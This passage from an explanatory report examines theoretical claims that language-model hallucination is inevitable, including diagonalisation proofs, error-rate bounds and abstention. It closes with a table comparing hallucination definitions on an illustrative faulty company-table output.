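In other words, no amount of training makes the model match f on every input. Any mismatch counts as a hallucination. If f(s) is one exact version of the Corvo tables, then putting Porto above Lisbon counts, and so does using "LIS" as a plant identifier instead of P1. "I don't know" also counts, unless it is the correct output. Yet Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which doesn't fit their formula.

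Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that constructs a function to differ from every item in a list. List all the models, with each training stage as a separate entry, and list all the inputs. Then make the correct answer to each input differ from the answer of the model at the same position. In this invented example, the correct answer is always one more than that model's answer:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
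|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 110 | 95 | 120 |
| Model 2 | 110 | 240 | 130 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 240 | 350 |
| Correct answer | 111 | 241 | 351 |

Model 1 is wrong on input 1, model 2 on input 2 and model 3 on input 3. To make every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, the correct answer to each input is defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that position in the list. Model 1 is then wrong on every input, and model 2 on every input from the second onwards. The argument works for any list of models that a program could generate, including a list of one.

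The theorem shows that no computable model can learn every computable function, so no training method can produce a model that is right about everything, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about a particular subject. The proof defines the correct answers in terms of the models' outputs so that each model gets some wrong, whereas the number of people at the Porto plant doesn't depend on what any model writes. A program could store a finite company database and answer every lookup correctly.

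Xu and colleagues also give less artificial examples. Listing every string of length n made from two letters takes exponentially many steps, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. But they accept that their general theorem doesn't apply when a model receives information about the correct answers from a source outside its training examples, such as a database. This exception matters for tables, because software can often look up the values.

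The theorem also does not give an error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that infinitely many inputs can have a tiny combined probability. Suppose the first input on a list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. The infinitely many inputs after the twentieth then together come up less than once in a million requests.

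Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises answers to short inputs, and the data it needs grow exponentially with input length. The result therefore isn't a practical cure, but it does show that inevitable hallucinations need not be frequent. Kalai and Vempala's bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does concern rates, and they too write that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

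Abstaining also changes what the theorem implies. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination and asks how wide a range of yes-or-no questions a system can answer without error. For a sufficiently powerful formal theory, no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. For simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer every question correctly. Imamura notes that neither result predicts how often a deployed model will be wrong.

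In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) treats the theorem as a practical limit on all current and future models and concludes that human oversight will remain necessary. Oversight may well be necessary, but the theorem is a poor argument for it, because a model could still correctly answer every question that a particular company asks.

### Each definition on the same output

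The table applies the report's main definitions to the faulty Corvo output. It has no separate column for the conflict between the stated total of 350 and the plants' sum of 370, because that conflict results from Porto's figure of 130.

| Definition | Porto's 130 staff | Ana Reis | Madrid row | Company_id C9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from the source | yes, intrinsic | yes, extrinsic | yes, extrinsic unless the text lists every plant | yes, as part of the row |
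| False about the world | yes, if the text is right | if she isn't the manager | if the plant doesn't exist | unclear, because C9 identifies no company |
| Confabulation | if wrong and it changes between attempts | if wrong and it changes between attempts | if wrong and it changes between attempts | not by itself, since identifiers are arbitrary |
| Self-contradiction | yes, with the total | no | only through C9 | yes, under the foreign key rule |
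| Invalid reasoning | only if a faulty step produced it | no sign of it | no sign of it | no sign of it |
| Irrelevant to the request | no | no | yes | yes, as part of the row |
| Names something nonexistent | no | if no such person exists | if the plant doesn't exist | yes |
| Outside the range of real data | only in combination with the total | no | no | yes, if real tables always obey the key rule |
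| False in the reference world | yes | no, because it is unknown | depends on the reference and the claim | yes, if the reference includes the rules |
| Differs from the only correct output | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The name Ana Reis, which the text doesn't mention, shows most clearly how the definitions differ. It is certain to count as a hallucination only under faithfulness to the source and under Xu and colleagues' exact match, which would also reject harmless differences such as row order. Under the reference-world definition, an evaluator would have to decide before checking the table whether names missing from the text are false or unknown.
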